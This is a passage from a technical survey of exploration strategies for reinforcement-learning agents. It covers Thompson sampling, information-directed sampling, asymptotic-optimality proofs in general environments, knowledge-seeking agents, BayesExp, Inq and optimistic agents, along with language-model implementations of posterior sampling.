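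Over 10,000 steps, always pulling the first arm would lead to a regret of 100, so searching would be worthwhile and the Bayes-optimal agent would search too. The Thompson sampler behaves the same way over both horizons. Russo and colleagues describe a gambler who plays a slot machine while waiting for friends, and who should settle for a good arm if there won't be time to try them all. For such cases they point to satisficing Thompson sampling, a variant that looks only for an action close enough to the best.

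### Actions that only inform

A Thompson sampler can also explore too little, because it only takes actions that are best under some hypothesis, however much it could learn from others. In an example from Russo and colleagues, one of $k$ ordinary actions yields a reward of 1 and the others yield 0. An additional action yields $1/(2\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the number of the good action. Taking the additional action once identifies the good action and sacrifices less than 1 in reward. But the additional action never yields more than 1/2, so the Thompson sampler never takes it. With $k = 100$, the agent again loses 49.5 in reward on average by trying the ordinary actions one after another.

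Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *Learning to Optimize via Information-Directed Sampling*, propose a rule that takes such information into account. At each step $t$, the agent chooses its action probabilities $\pi$ to minimize

$$\frac{\Delta_t(\pi)^2}{g_t(\pi)} .$$

Here $\Delta_t(\pi)$ is the reward the agent expects to lose on this step compared with the best action. The information gain $g_t(\pi)$ is the expected reduction in the entropy of its beliefs about which action is best, so it excludes information that doesn't help identify that action.

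In the example with 100 ordinary actions, the revealing action has an expected loss of 0.97 and provides 6.6 bits of information, so its ratio is about 0.14. An ordinary action has an expected loss of 0.99 and provides 0.08 bits, for a ratio of about 12. The agent therefore takes the revealing action first.

Information-directed sampling also reduces the excessive search in the family of Leike and colleagues. The first arm loses only 0.01 per step but provides no information. The ratio is lowest when the agent tries one of the other arms on about 1% of steps, so its regret over 100 steps is about 2. Over longer horizons, however, exploring this rarely leads to more regret than Thompson sampling. The agent needs about 5,000 steps on average to find the best arm and loses almost 100 before finding it, twice as much as a Thompson sampler.

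Russo and Van Roy prove that the regret bounds they derived for Thompson sampling through the same ratio also hold for information-directed sampling. In their simulations, information-directed sampling outperformed Thompson sampling on standard bandits. However, it looks only one step ahead and does not account for discounting, and minimizing the ratio can be computationally demanding. They describe the method as a substitute for the Bayes-optimal policy, which is generally infeasible to compute.

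### Cheaper planning and a fair vote

The main practical reason for using Thompson sampling is computational. A Bayes-optimal agent has to plan for every way its beliefs might change. With two actions and two possible observations, there are $4^{20}$ (about a trillion) possible histories of 20 steps. Arumugam and Griffiths (2025), in *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, note that the number of possible belief states grows exponentially with the horizon even in a simple finite decision process. The Gittins index avoids this growth only in special cases, such as independent arms. A Thompson sampler plans for one environment at a time and treats it as known. If that environment is a finite decision process, standard algorithms can solve it in time polynomial in its size.

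A more philosophical defense presents Thompson sampling as a fair division of control among hypotheses. Let $a_\nu$ be the action that hypothesis $\nu$ favors, and suppose the agent chooses its action probabilities $p$ to maximize

$$\sum_\nu w(\nu \mid h_{<t})\,\ln p(a_\nu) .$$

The solution gives each action a probability equal to the total weight of the hypotheses that favor it, which is Thompson's rule. If two hypotheses have weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and favor different actions, the agent takes those actions with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. Without the logarithm, which goes to minus infinity when a hypothesis gets no share, the agent would always follow the hypothesis with more weight. An improbable hypothesis also gets no extra influence over the agent's actions by predicting an enormous reward.

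The same feature makes the agent insensitive to large losses. Suppose one action is worth 0.5 for certain, and another is worth 0.501 under hypotheses with total weight 0.99 but leads to permanent zero reward under the rest. The risky action has an expected value of about 0.496, so the Bayes-optimal agent declines it, but the Thompson sampler takes it with probability 0.99.

How much a Thompson sampler explores also depends on how the designer divides the agent's uncertainty into hypotheses. In the earlier example, where action A leads to heaven with probability 0.7 and action B with probability 0.5, the division made no difference to the Bayes-optimal agent. A Thompson sampler always takes A if a single hypothesis includes both probabilities. If each combination of outcomes is a separate deterministic hypothesis, and the two outcomes are independent, it takes B at least 15% of the time,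 because that is the probability that only B leads to heaven. In an extreme case, Leike and colleagues include the mixture $\xi$ itself as one hypothesis and give it nearly all the weight, so the agent draws $\xi$ almost every time and mostly acts like the Bayes-optimal agent.

### Posterior sampling with language models

Exact posteriors are rarely available for tasks described in ordinary language, so Arumugam and Griffiths divide the algorithm among three language models. One keeps a written summary of what the agent knows and how uncertain it is, another proposes a plausible hypothesis based on this summary, and a third acts as if that hypothesis were true. None of the prompts includes an instruction to explore.

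The method was tested on a bandit with five arms, one of which pays at a rate of 0.6 and the others at 0.4. Over 100 steps and 20 trials, it had lower regret than ordinary Thompson sampling when the sampling model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, was 1.2. At a temperature of 1 or lower, the model often proposed a hypothesis that favored the arm with the most wins so far, so the agent behaved greedily. The method produces exploration only if the model's draws reflect its uncertainty.

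The method explored more effectively than three existing designs for language agents when guessing a three-digit code and playing Wordle. Results were mixed on RiverSwim, a task in which the agent must swim against a current to reach a large reward. In a version with only three states, regret grew linearly with OpenAI's GPT-4o but was about as low as the standard algorithm's with the more capable o1-mini. Planning problems returned on a larger river. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) recommends the design as a template and cites its success on Wordle, but the consequences of each guess in that game are deterministic.

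The prior limited performance in a customer service task, where the agent had 20 attempts to solve a customer's problem. GPT-4o's list of possible causes sometimes left out the real one, and posterior sampling cannot draw a hypothesis that is not in the prior. Once Arumugam and Griffiths made sure the list included the real cause, without telling the agent which one it was, the method did far better than the alternatives.

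Other work uses the randomness of a model's output more directly. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) describes a method that adjusts the temperature as a stand-in for posterior uncertainty. But a high temperature makes a model's output more varied even when the model has no reason to be uncertain. *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (2026) argues that a model that revises its code after seeing test results approximates Thompson sampling, and derives a regret bound from this. The indirect evidence for the approximation is that the programs stay diverse from round to round and the model's implicit beliefs narrow as feedback accumulates. *Prompt Driven Exploration* (2026) applies a similar principle to robots by sampling a prompt, which determines the robot's policy, and using the results to refine later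 prompts.

In *Thompson Sampling via Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Menet, Terzić and colleagues (2025) train a language model to produce each candidate with roughly the probability that it is the best. This avoids searching for the best candidate under each draw, which is impossible when there are, for instance, $20^{100}$ protein sequences of length 100. They compared the method with seven others on improving answers to frequently asked questions, finding heat-stable proteins and designing quantum circuits. Over 25 random seeds, it needed the fewest evaluations to find good candidates. A version of Thompson sampling that relied on the prompt alone did significantly worse.

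The training has to be gradual because a high learning rate made the model lose useful knowledge from its original training and stop improving. The training objective for this approximation to Thompson sampling also adds an explicit exploration bonus to each candidate's estimated reward. The bonus, which exact Thompson sampling does not need, is larger for candidates whose reward is more uncertain and for those the model rarely produces.

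## What Thompson sampling guarantees in general environments

The regret bounds for Thompson sampling on bandits and episodic decision processes hold only because a mistake can do limited damage there. Leike and colleagues dropped this restriction in 2016 and proved that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean in general environments. Their agent repeats three steps:

1. Draw an environment $\rho$ from the posterior.
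2. Follow the optimal policy for $\rho$ for one effective horizon, $H_t(\varepsilon_t)$ steps.
3. Update the posterior on everything that happened, and draw again.

The tolerance $\varepsilon_t$ can be any sequence that decreases to zero, so each sample covers a growing share of the remaining discount weight. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the agent keeps a sample for 44 steps when $\varepsilon_t = 0.01$ and for 66 steps when $\varepsilon_t = 0.001$.

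The theorem assumes that the agent's class of environments is countable, that it contains the true environment $\mu$, and that the prior gives every environment in it some weight. There are finitely many actions, observations and rewards. The environments may involve chance, hidden states and traps, and nothing in them has to recur. Under these assumptions, the Thompson sampling policy $\pi_T$ satisfies

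$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi_T}_\mu\left[V^*_\mu(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi_T}_\mu(h_{<t})\right] \to 0 .$$

The theorem holds for every discount function. It covers the class of all computable environments because that class is countable. No deterministic policy can meet the same criterion in that class if the discount function is computable.

### Why the sampled policies become good

To give an intuition, Leike sorts hypotheses by what the agent learns from acting on them. Suppose one arm always gives a reward of 0.5 and another always gives 0.8. One optimistic hypothesis is that the 0.5 arm gives 1. If the agent draws this hypothesis, it pulls that arm, gets 0.5, and rules the hypothesis out.

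A pessimistic hypothesis might be that the 0.8 arm gives no reward. If a Thompson sampler draws this hypothesis, it pulls the 0.5 arm, gets exactly the reward it expected, and learns nothing. Such hypotheses can stop a Bayes-optimal agent from ever exploring. But a Thompson sampler also draws the true hypothesis from time to time. It then pulls the 0.8 arm and refutes the pessimistic hypothesis.

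This argument is fairly easy to make rigorous when environments are deterministic. When they involve chance, a disappointing reward may just be bad luck, so the general proof instead looks at whether the agent's remaining hypotheses agree with one another:

1. The posterior weight of $\mu$ stays above zero with probability 1. Misleading observations can lower it, but the probability that it ever falls to a hundredth of its prior value is at most 1/100, and similarly for any other fraction.
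2. All the posterior weights converge. From some time on, a finite set of hypotheses that includes $\mu$ therefore holds nearly all the weight, and those weights hardly change. Call these hypotheses the survivors, and let $w_{\min}$ be the lowest weight that any of them ever has.
3. By the Blackwell–Dubins merging theorem, the agent's predictions become accurate for its own policy. This would happen whichever environment in the class were the true one. It follows that the survivors come to make nearly the same predictions about the agent's own policy.
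4. That policy includes the optimal policy of every survivor. One effective horizon, counted from any step, overlaps at most two samples, and the agent draws a given survivor both times with probability at least $w_{\min}^2$. If two survivors differed by $d$ about what follows from a third survivor's optimal policy, they would differ by at least $w_{\min}^2 d$ about the agent's own policy. Since the latter difference goes to zero, $d$ does too.
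5. Suppose the agent draws a survivor $\rho$, and let $d$ now bound how much $\rho$ and $\mu$ differ about the value of either one's optimal policy. Then

$$V^*_\mu \;\le\; V^{\pi^*_\mu}_\rho + d \;\le\; V^{\pi^*_\rho}_\rho + d \;\le\; V^{\pi^*_\rho}_\mu + 2d .$$

The middle inequality holds because $\pi^*_\rho$ is the best policy in $\rho$. The agent's current policy is therefore within $2d$ of optimal in the true environment.

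For example, if $w_{\min} = 0.1$, the agent follows any given survivor's policy for two samples in a row with probability at least 0.01. A disagreement of 0.02 about that policy therefore means a disagreement of at least 0.0002 about the agent's own policy, and experience eventually removes a disagreement of that size. The agent can still draw a hypothesis that is not a survivor, but the probability of this becomes arbitrarily small, so the expected gap goes to zero.

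### How the agent escapes a bad prior

A Bayes-optimal agent can fail at step 4 because it may only ever follow the course of action that looks best on average. Under a dogmatic prior, for example, it may never leave a prescribed policy because it believes that doing so risks zero reward forever.

In the earlier example with arms that pay 0.2 and 1, the agent assigns hell a probability of 10/11. If its only other hypothesis is the truth, a Thompson sampler has a 1/11 chance on each draw of pulling the better arm, which refutes hell. The probability that it still hasn't pulled that arm after 50 draws, or about 2,200 steps at 44 steps per draw, is less than 1%.

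A stronger prior against the true environment delays the agent from sampling it but doesn't prevent it. If the agent gives the truth a weight of one in a million, it needs about a million draws on average to sample it. The theorem holds even if hell is real, because no policy does better once the agent is there, so the gap between the agent's value and the optimal value is zero.

Thompson sampling also avoids the "good enough" effect that stops AIXI from exploring. In the earlier example, a risky action starts to give reward at an unknown date. The Bayes-optimal agent gave up after the action failed at time 100, although it still assigned probability 1/103 to the date being later. A Thompson sampler draws one of these later dates with probability 1/103 each time it samples. By time 10,000, about 99% of the probability assigned to these later dates is on dates that have already passed. If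 the agent draws one of those, it tries the risky action at once, and if the true date was 150, a single try is enough to discover that the action now gives reward.

If the risky action never succeeds, each failure makes the next try less likely. After a failure at time 10,000, the agent assigns a total probability of 1/10,003 to all later dates. So it never stops exploring, but it does so less and less often.

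### Why convergence is only in mean

Because exploration never stops, the gap may keep returning, as in an example from Leike and colleagues. Action $\beta$ gives a reward of 1/2. Taking $\alpha$ twice in a row tests for a higher reward, but the test itself gives no reward and, in the true environment, never leads to a higher one. The agent also considers environments $\nu_1, \nu_2, \dots$, where in $\nu_k$ the test leads to a higher reward from step $k$ on.

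After the first $\alpha$, the best course in the true environment is to turn back. The agent then gets nothing for one step and 1/2 at every later step, for a value of $\gamma/2$. But a Thompson sampler that has begun the test will finish it, because it keeps its sample for a whole horizon. It gets nothing for at least two steps, so its value is at most $\gamma^2/2$. The gap is therefore at least

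$$\frac{\gamma-\gamma^2}{2},$$

or 0.045 for $\gamma = 0.9$.

A failed test at step $t$ rules out only the environments that would have given a reward by then. Those that give it later keep at least their prior weight, so the agent has a constant chance of drawing one of them until it tests again. With probability 1 it runs infinitely many tests, and the gap reaches 0.045 each time. The agent is therefore not strongly asymptotically optimal, although the expected gap goes to zero because the tests become rarer.

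The agent could avoid most of this loss by reconsidering after the first $\alpha$. Leike and colleagues expect that resampling at every step would make Thompson sampling strongly optimal, given strong assumptions on the discount function, though Leike calls this very inefficient in practice. Inq, which is strongly optimal for bounded horizons, decides at each step whether to keep exploring.

*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gets a guarantee with probability 1 by allowing a small permanent gap. Its agent, AIQI, has no model of the environment. It predicts the reward it will collect over a fixed number of steps after each possible action, and takes the action with the highest prediction. With a small fixed probability, it takes a random action instead. This permanently reduces its reward somewhat, but ensures that it never stops trying short sequences of actions. For any $\varepsilon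 > 0$, some choice of settings makes the gap eventually stay within $\varepsilon$, up to an arbitrarily small margin, with probability 1. No deterministic policy can do this for $\varepsilon$ below 1/4.

AIQI's guarantee requires that its hypotheses include the true distribution of its own future rewards, which depends on how AIQI will act. Under this guarantee, AIQI's gap need not shrink to zero, whereas a Thompson sampler's gap shrinks to zero in expectation but may occasionally be large.

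### Is Thompson sampling weakly optimal?

Convergence in mean does not imply weak asymptotic optimality, as the earlier bandit agent with stretches of doubling length shows.

In their 2016 paper, Leike and colleagues explicitly leave open whether their agent is weakly optimal, and Leike leaves it open again in the thesis. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues claim only convergence in mean in their 2017 summary of the result, *On Thompson Sampling and Asymptotic Optimality*. Yet in the 2019 paper that introduced Inq, Cohen and colleagues write that the 2016 paper showed the agent to be weakly optimal in all computable environments. Cohen and colleagues repeat this in a 2020 paper whose theorems about traps concern strongly and weakly optimal agents. Both papers cite only the 2016 result, which does not establish weak optimality, and neither gives a proof.

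For very patient agents, the claim is false in some classes of environments. Suppose the discount is $1/(t(t+1))$, and in the true environment the action "up" gives reward 1/2 and "down" gives 1/4. In the alternative $\nu_k$, playing down at every step from some $s \ge k$ through $2s$ makes every later down give reward 1. If the agent draws $\nu_k$ after step $k$, it plays this whole run of downs, because it follows a sample drawn at step $s$ for $99s$ steps even when $\varepsilon_t = 0.01$.

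As with the two-step test, a failed run does not affect the later alternatives, so with probability 1 the agent makes infinitely many runs. Each run raises the average gap back to at least 1/64, by the same calculation as for Lattimore and Hutter's deterministic policies. The expected gap still goes to zero, because a run becomes less and less likely at any given time.

Weak optimality therefore needs some limit on how fast the horizon grows, as it does for BayesExp. Thompson sampling seems likely to be weakly optimal under geometric discounting. The agent then follows each sample for only a few dozen steps at first, and this period grows slowly. No single bad draw can therefore change the average gap much, and the share of bad draws should shrink along with their probability. But the 2016 proof bounds the probability of a large gap at a given time, not the average gap along a single history.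 The question still appears to be open.

### From asymptotic optimality to low regret

A small gap does not by itself imply low regret, but the two are linked if past mistakes eventually stop mattering. Leike and colleagues call an environment recoverable if

$$\sup_\pi\left|\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi^*_\mu}_\mu\big[V^*_\mu(h_{<t})\big] - \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_\mu\big[V^*_\mu(h_{<t})\big]\right| \to 0 .$$

The first term is the value from step $t$ on for an agent that has followed the optimal policy from the start. The second is the value for an agent that has followed some other policy $\pi$, however bad, and switches to the optimal policy at step $t$. In the heaven and hell example the difference can stay at 1 forever, so that environment is not recoverable. In a bandit the difference is always zero, because earlier pulls do not affect later rewards.

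The discount function must also give every step positive weight, its weights must never increase, and its effective horizon must grow more slowly than $t$. These conditions are needed because regret counts all rewards equally, while the gap counts discounted rewards. If the discount gave zero weight to every second step, an agent could collect nothing on those steps and still have a gap of zero, but its regret could be $m/2$ after $m$ steps. If the horizon grew in proportion to the agent's age, a single round of exploration could reduce the agent's total reward so far by a fixed fraction, and this could happen repeatedly.

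Under these conditions, Leike and colleagues prove that any policy that is asymptotically optimal in mean has regret that grows more slowly than $m$. The proof turns discounted losses into undiscounted ones. Suppose that from step $t_0$ on, the agent's expected discounted future loss, compared with any other policy followed from the start, is less than $\varepsilon$. Then its regret after $m$ steps is at most

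$$\varepsilon m + (1-\varepsilon)\,t_0 + \varepsilon + H_m(\varepsilon)\,\frac{1+\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon} .$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $t_0 = 10{,}000$, this comes to just under 20,000 after a million steps, or about 0.02 per step. As $m$ grows, the regret per step falls towards $\varepsilon$, and $\varepsilon$ can be as small as one likes if $t_0$ is large enough.

Thompson sampling has sublinear regret in every recoverable environment in its class, given a suitable discount. Leike and colleagues point out that every countable class of recoverable environments is therefore learnable.

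The Bayes-optimal agent has no such guarantee, even on a bandit. It gives the unknown arm a 5% chance of being good, and if the arm is good, the agent's regret is $m/2$. Suppose a Thompson sampler has the same beliefs and keeps each sample for 44 steps. It goes through 19 samples on average before it tries the arm, losing 0.5 per step until then, so its total regret averages about 418 however long it runs.

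Recoverability is a demanding condition under geometric discounting because the horizon does not grow, so the time needed to recover from a mistake does not shrink relative to it. Suppose an agent starts in a room that gives a reward of 0.5 per step, and a room ten steps away gives 1, with no reward while walking. With $\gamma = 0.9$, moving has a normalized value of $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$ and staying has a value of 0.5, so an agent that knows the environment stays forever. Its regret over $m$ steps is $m/2 - 10$ for large $m$. The environment has no traps, since the agent can always walk between the rooms, but it is not recoverable under this discount.

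Under the discount $e^{-\sqrt t}/\sqrt t$, the horizon grows, so ten steps matter less and less. The informed agent moves after about 60 steps, and its regret stays at about 30. More generally, if the horizon grows without limit, every weakly communicating decision process with finitely many states is recoverable, even if the agent cannot fully observe the state.

Sublinear regret does not imply asymptotic optimality in mean. The earlier agent that pulls the poor arm at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on has regret below 7 after a million steps, but its expected gap does not go to zero, because it rises again at every power of two.

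### How long it takes

The theorem gives no bound on when the gap becomes small, and Leike and colleagues think a specific rate is probably impossible for so large a class of environments. An agent could perform badly for its first billion steps and still satisfy the definition. An agent with discount factor $\gamma = 0.9$ gives 99% of the weight to rewards in its next 44 steps, but the guarantee concerns only the distant future.

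Adelman, Keceli and Olivares Nadal (2024) do obtain a rate in *Thompson Sampling for Infinite-Horizon Discounted Decision Processes*, but under much stronger assumptions. Their decision processes have geometric discounting, and rewards and transitions depend on an unknown parameter with finitely many possible values. States and actions may be continuous. They assume that transition densities are positive everywhere, which rules out traps, and that the agent's observations distinguish the possible parameter values well enough.

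Their agent draws a new sample at every step, and its expected gap goes to zero exponentially fast. Under mild further conditions, the gap itself goes to zero with probability 1, and the agent becomes certain of the true parameter. The two-step test cannot recur forever in this setting, because that example requires infinitely many untested hypotheses.

The 2016 theorem also doesn't cover uncountable classes, such as all bandits whose arms may give rewards at any rate between 0 and 1. Any single combination of rates then has prior probability zero, and the proof divides by the prior probability of the truth. Adelman and colleagues point to a 2019 analysis by Dragan Banjević and Michael Jong Kim that allows continuous parameters but measures long-run average cost instead of discounted reward. Other work applies the theorem unchanged in new settings, such as Wyeth and colleagues' work on agents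 that play unknown games against one another.

### What the agent never learns

Even in the limit, a Thompson sampler learns only about policies that are optimal under some hypothesis it still considers possible. Like the Bayes-optimal agent, it never pulls an arm that gives a reward of either 0.4 or 0 when another arm always gives 0.5. It still acts optimally, and its posterior settles on a set of environments that its actions cannot distinguish. Leike and colleagues consider this an advantage for an agent meant to maximize reward, since understanding the whole environment would require studying parts already known to give little reward.

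But ignoring poor actions can also slow the search for reward, as in the earlier example of an action whose only use is to provide information. Leike and colleagues cite a similar result by Tor Lattimore and Csaba Szepesvári on linear bandits, in which each arm's expected reward is a linear function of its known features, so one arm's rewards give information about other arms. The most efficient way to explore these bandits can include pulling arms that are almost certainly not the best, which a Thompson sampler hardly ever does.

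## Exploring to gain information, and exploring from optimism

A Thompson sampler only takes actions that are best under some hypothesis, so it can pass up an action that would teach it a lot. Other agents explore in random bursts, plan experiments for the information they yield, or assume the best about anything they have not yet ruled out. Cohen and colleagues list information-based strategies among the only known methods for learning general environments.

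### Random bursts

Lattimore and Hutter followed their 2011 impossibility results with an agent that is weakly asymptotically optimal. It goes through a fixed list of all deterministic computable environments, without assigning them probabilities, and acts optimally for the first one that fits its history. At each step $t$, it also has a probability of $1/t$ of starting a burst of random actions that lasts $\ln t$ steps.

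Under geometric discounting, this agent is weakly optimal with probability 1 in every deterministic computable environment. It never moves past the true environment on its list, so it eventually settles on one model, which may be false. Experience never contradicts this model, so it correctly predicts what happens under the policy the agent normally follows.

Suppose this policy falls well short of the optimum on a substantial share of steps. The probabilities $1/t$ over those steps add up to infinity, so infinitely many bursts start at those steps. Late bursts last longer than the effective horizon, and in one of them the agent's random actions will eventually follow the truly optimal policy. The model must be wrong about what that policy earns, or the agent would already have been following it. The burst therefore refutes the model, which contradicts the assumption that the agent had settled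 on it.

The bursts take up only about 100 of the first million steps, but they are very unlikely to find anything difficult. With $\gamma = 0.9$, bursts don't reach 44 steps until around step $10^{19}$. If there are two actions, a burst of that length has about one chance in 18 trillion of matching a given 44-step plan. Lattimore and Hutter expected AIXI to become weakly optimal too if it explored in similar bursts.

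### Knowledge-seeking agents

A knowledge-seeking agent is a Bayesian agent whose utility comes from learning about its environment (*AIXIjs*, 2017). It plans its experiments instead of leaving them to chance. Because it gains utility by exploring, it faces no trade-off between exploring and exploiting.

How one measures learning matters. Orseau's 2011 version seeks surprise, meaning observations to which the mixture $\xi$ assigns low probability. This works in deterministic environments, where an observation can surprise the agent only if the agent is uncertain which environment it is in. But in stochastic environments, noise also surprises the agent.

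Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, solved this problem with an agent that maximizes expected information gain. Over the next $m$ steps, the information value of a policy $\pi$ is

$$V^{\pi,m}_{\mathrm{IG}}(h_{<t}) = \sum_\nu w(\nu \mid h_{<t})\,\mathrm{KL}_m(\nu^\pi,\xi^\pi \mid h_{<t}) .$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}_m$ measures how much the predictions of hypothesis $\nu$ differ from those of the mixture when the agent follows $\pi$. If all the hypotheses make the same predictions, the policy has no information value, no matter how random the outcome is. The sum is how much the agent expects the entropy of its beliefs to fall.

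For example, suppose one arm pays out exactly half the time, and another pays out at a rate of either 1/3 or 2/3, each equally likely. Either arm's result has one bit of entropy, so the surprise-seeking agent is indifferent between them. The information-seeking agent pulls the second arm, because its information gain is about 0.08 bits and the first arm's is zero. If the first arm also displayed a random number from 1 to 1,000, the surprise-seeking agent would pull it forever.

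Leike adds a case in which seeking surprise fails even without noisy observations. Two environments are equally likely, and either may stop responding after any action. Action $\alpha$ gets a response with probability 0.1, and that response reveals the environment. Action $\beta$ gets a response with probability 0.5, but the response is the same in both environments. The surprise-seeking agent prefers $\beta$ because its expected surprise is 0.5 bits, against 0.43 for $\alpha$, so it learns nothing about which environment it is in.

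The information-seeking agent learns to predict the consequences of every course of action, including those it does not take, whereas a reward-maximizing Bayesian agent is guaranteed to learn to predict only the consequences of its own policy. Orseau and colleagues also show that the information-seeking agent avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. But its objective does not include reward, so a designer who wants reward must combine it with something else.

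### BayesExp

BayesExp, from Tor Lattimore's 2013 thesis, combines the information-seeking agent with the Bayes-optimal one. It uses a threshold $\varepsilon_t$ that falls towards zero over time. At step $t$, it calculates the most information it could expect to gain over the effective horizon, which is the next $H_t(\varepsilon_t)$ steps. If this exceeds $\varepsilon_t$, the agent follows the best information-seeking policy for that whole horizon. Otherwise it takes one Bayes-optimal action and checks again.

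The information the agent expects to gain over its whole life cannot exceed the entropy of its prior, which is 10 bits for 1,024 equally likely environments. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon_t = 1/\sqrt t$, the threshold at step $10^{10}$ is 0.00001 bits. Every exploration phase up to then had a larger expected gain, so the agent can expect at most a million such phases. Each lasts at most 110 steps, so exploration is expected to take up no more than about 1% of those $10^{10}$ steps.

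While the agent is exploiting, it would learn little from any course of action, so its predictions about all of them must be nearly right over its horizon. The Bayes-optimal action is then nearly as good as the best one. BayesExp is therefore weakly optimal in every computable environment, provided that its horizon never shrinks and grows more slowly than its age, so that the threshold can fall slowly enough.

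BayesExp always takes the same action after the same history, so the impossibility theorem for deterministic policies applies to it. If the discount function is computable, BayesExp cannot be optimal in the strong sense or in mean. However, *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Exploration* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2014) shows that carefully combining Bayes-optimal and exploring policies, as BayesExp does, achieves the best possible worst-case sample complexity in a very general class of environments. Sample complexity is the number of steps on which an agent does noticeably worse than it could.

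### Inq

Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 that the Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, or Inq, is strongly asymptotically optimal. Inq normally takes the Bayes-optimal action, but at every step it may instead take an action from an "expedition", a plan for gaining as much information as possible over a fixed number of steps.

Inq considers expeditions of every length $m$. It also considers those that it could have begun $k$ steps ago, for every $k$ less than $m$, so that it has some chance of carrying an expedition through. It takes the action that such an expedition prescribes with probability

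$$p_{m,k}(h_{<t}) = \min\left\{\eta\,G_{m,k},\ \frac{1}{m^2(m+1)}\right\},$$

where $G_{m,k}$ is the information that the expedition promised at its start and $\eta$ is a constant that the designer chooses. The more Inq expects to learn, the more likely it is to explore. The cap is 1/2 for expeditions of one step, 1/12 for two steps and 1/1,100 for ten. Since there are $m$ possible starting points for each length $m$, the caps add up to exactly 1.

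Inq makes a new decision at every step, so to complete a ten-step expedition it must choose that expedition ten times in a row, which has a probability of less than one in $10^{30}$. Cohen and colleagues grant that this may seem inefficient, but if Inq had to finish every expedition it began, its value would plummet repeatedly.

The proof of strong optimality has four steps:

1. **Information runs out.** If an expedition kept promising a fixed amount of information, Inq would complete it again and again and learn more than there is to know. More precisely, for every length $m$,
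$$\mathbb{E}_\mu\left[\sum_t p_{m,0}(h_{<t})^{m+1}\right] \le \frac{m\,\eta\,\mathrm{Ent}(w)}{w(\mu)} ,$$
where $\mathrm{Ent}(w)$ is the entropy of the prior. The sum is finite, so $p_{m,0}$ goes to zero with probability 1.
2. **Exploration fades.** Expeditions of 100 steps or more have a total probability of at most 1/100 because of the caps, and the probability of every shorter one goes to zero. The same holds for any other cut-off, so the total probability of exploring goes to zero.
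3. **Predictions become accurate.** The squared error in the mixture's probability for any sequence of $m$ observations and rewards, under any course of action, is at most $G_{m,0}/w(\mu \mid h_{<t})$, where $G_{m,0}$ is the information that the best $m$-step expedition promises if it starts now. This value goes to zero, and the posterior weight of the truth does not.
4. **Exploitation becomes optimal.** Inq now knows what every course of action would earn over its horizon, and it almost always takes the action that looks best.

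The first step requires a prior with finite entropy. Cohen and colleagues ensure this by using weights proportional to $2^{-K(\nu)(1+\varepsilon)}$, which fall slightly faster with complexity than AIXI's. Any finite-entropy prior that includes the true environment would also work.

With 1,024 equally likely environments and $\eta = 1$, the bound allows one-step expeditions to have a probability of at least 0.1 for about a million steps on average. The bound is far larger for longer expeditions.

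### Why Inq escapes the impossibility theorem

The impossibility theorem relies on there being a time after which a deterministic agent runs no more long tests. Inq has no such time, because its probability of running a test can go to zero without it ever stopping testing altogether.

A fixed schedule of random actions can do this too, but it may miss rare opportunities. In the earlier example, the door to a reward of 1 forever opens only if the agent gives up its usual reward of 1/2 and plays "down" at step 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on.

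Suppose Inq assigns a probability of 1% to the door existing, and otherwise believes that down never does anything. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a Bayes-optimal agent with these beliefs would never try the door. Playing down at one of the special steps and observing the next reward would reveal whether the door exists, for an expected information gain of about 0.08 bits. Playing up provides no evidence, so this expected gain does not decline. With $\eta = 1$, Inq therefore tries the door with a probability of at least 0.08 at each opportunity, and is certain to try it eventually. It then stops exploring because it has nothing left to learn.

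"Eventually" can be a very long time. If Inq tries with probability 0.08 at each opportunity, it needs about 12 opportunities on average, and the twelfth comes at step $2^{4096}$, a number with more than 1,200 digits.

The guarantee also requires a bounded horizon. The proof shows that Inq's predictions about the next $m$ steps become accurate for any fixed $m$, but an agent whose horizon grows needs accurate predictions about more and more steps. For example, if the error about the next $m$ steps at time $t$ were $m/(m+t)$, it would go to zero for every fixed $m$, but an agent that looked $t$ steps ahead at time $t$ would always have an error of 1/2.

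Cohen and colleagues suspect that Inq is not strongly optimal with an unbounded horizon, and weakly suspect that no agent could be. They leave both questions open.

### Optimism

An optimistic agent acts on the most favourable hypothesis it has not yet ruled out. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2012) applies this principle to any finite class of environments, without assuming that states recur or that the agent can escape them.

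If the environments are deterministic, the agent picks the one with the highest optimal value from its current position and follows the optimal policy for that environment until an observation contradicts it. Then it picks again from the remaining ones. Each contradiction removes at least one environment, so there can be only finitely many contradictions. After the last one, the agent receives the full value its hypothesis predicts. This value is at least as high as what the best policy can earn in the true environment, so the agent is acting optimally even if the hypothesis is false.

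This argument also limits the number of mistakes, because the agent can do noticeably worse than the optimum only within one horizon before a contradiction. With 100 environments and $\gamma = 0.9$, its value is more than 0.01 below the optimum on fewer than 4,400 steps.

The optimist ignores how probable its hypotheses are. It immediately tries an unknown arm that might yield 1, whether the probability is 40% or 5%. A dogmatic prior has no effect on it as long as it could get more reward under some hypothesis without hell. But the optimist also ignores how much reward it loses by searching. In the earlier bandit, where one arm always yields 0.99 and a single good arm is hidden among 100 others, it searches through the hundred just as a Thompson sampler does.

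In stochastic environments, observations may never strictly contradict a false hypothesis, so the agent drops any hypothesis that gives the history less than $z$ times the highest probability any hypothesis gives it. For example, if an arm pays out at a rate of either 1/3 or 2/3 and $z = 0.0001$, the agent drops the 2/3 hypothesis once losses outnumber wins by 14. This takes about 42 pulls on average if the true rate is 1/3.

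Bad luck can also make the agent discard the true environment. Sunehag and Hutter prove that, with probability at least $1 - z(n-1)$ for $n$ environments, the gap eventually stays below any given size. For 100 environments and $z = 0.0001$, this bound is about 0.99. A smaller $z$ raises the bound but makes the agent slower to discard overly optimistic hypotheses.

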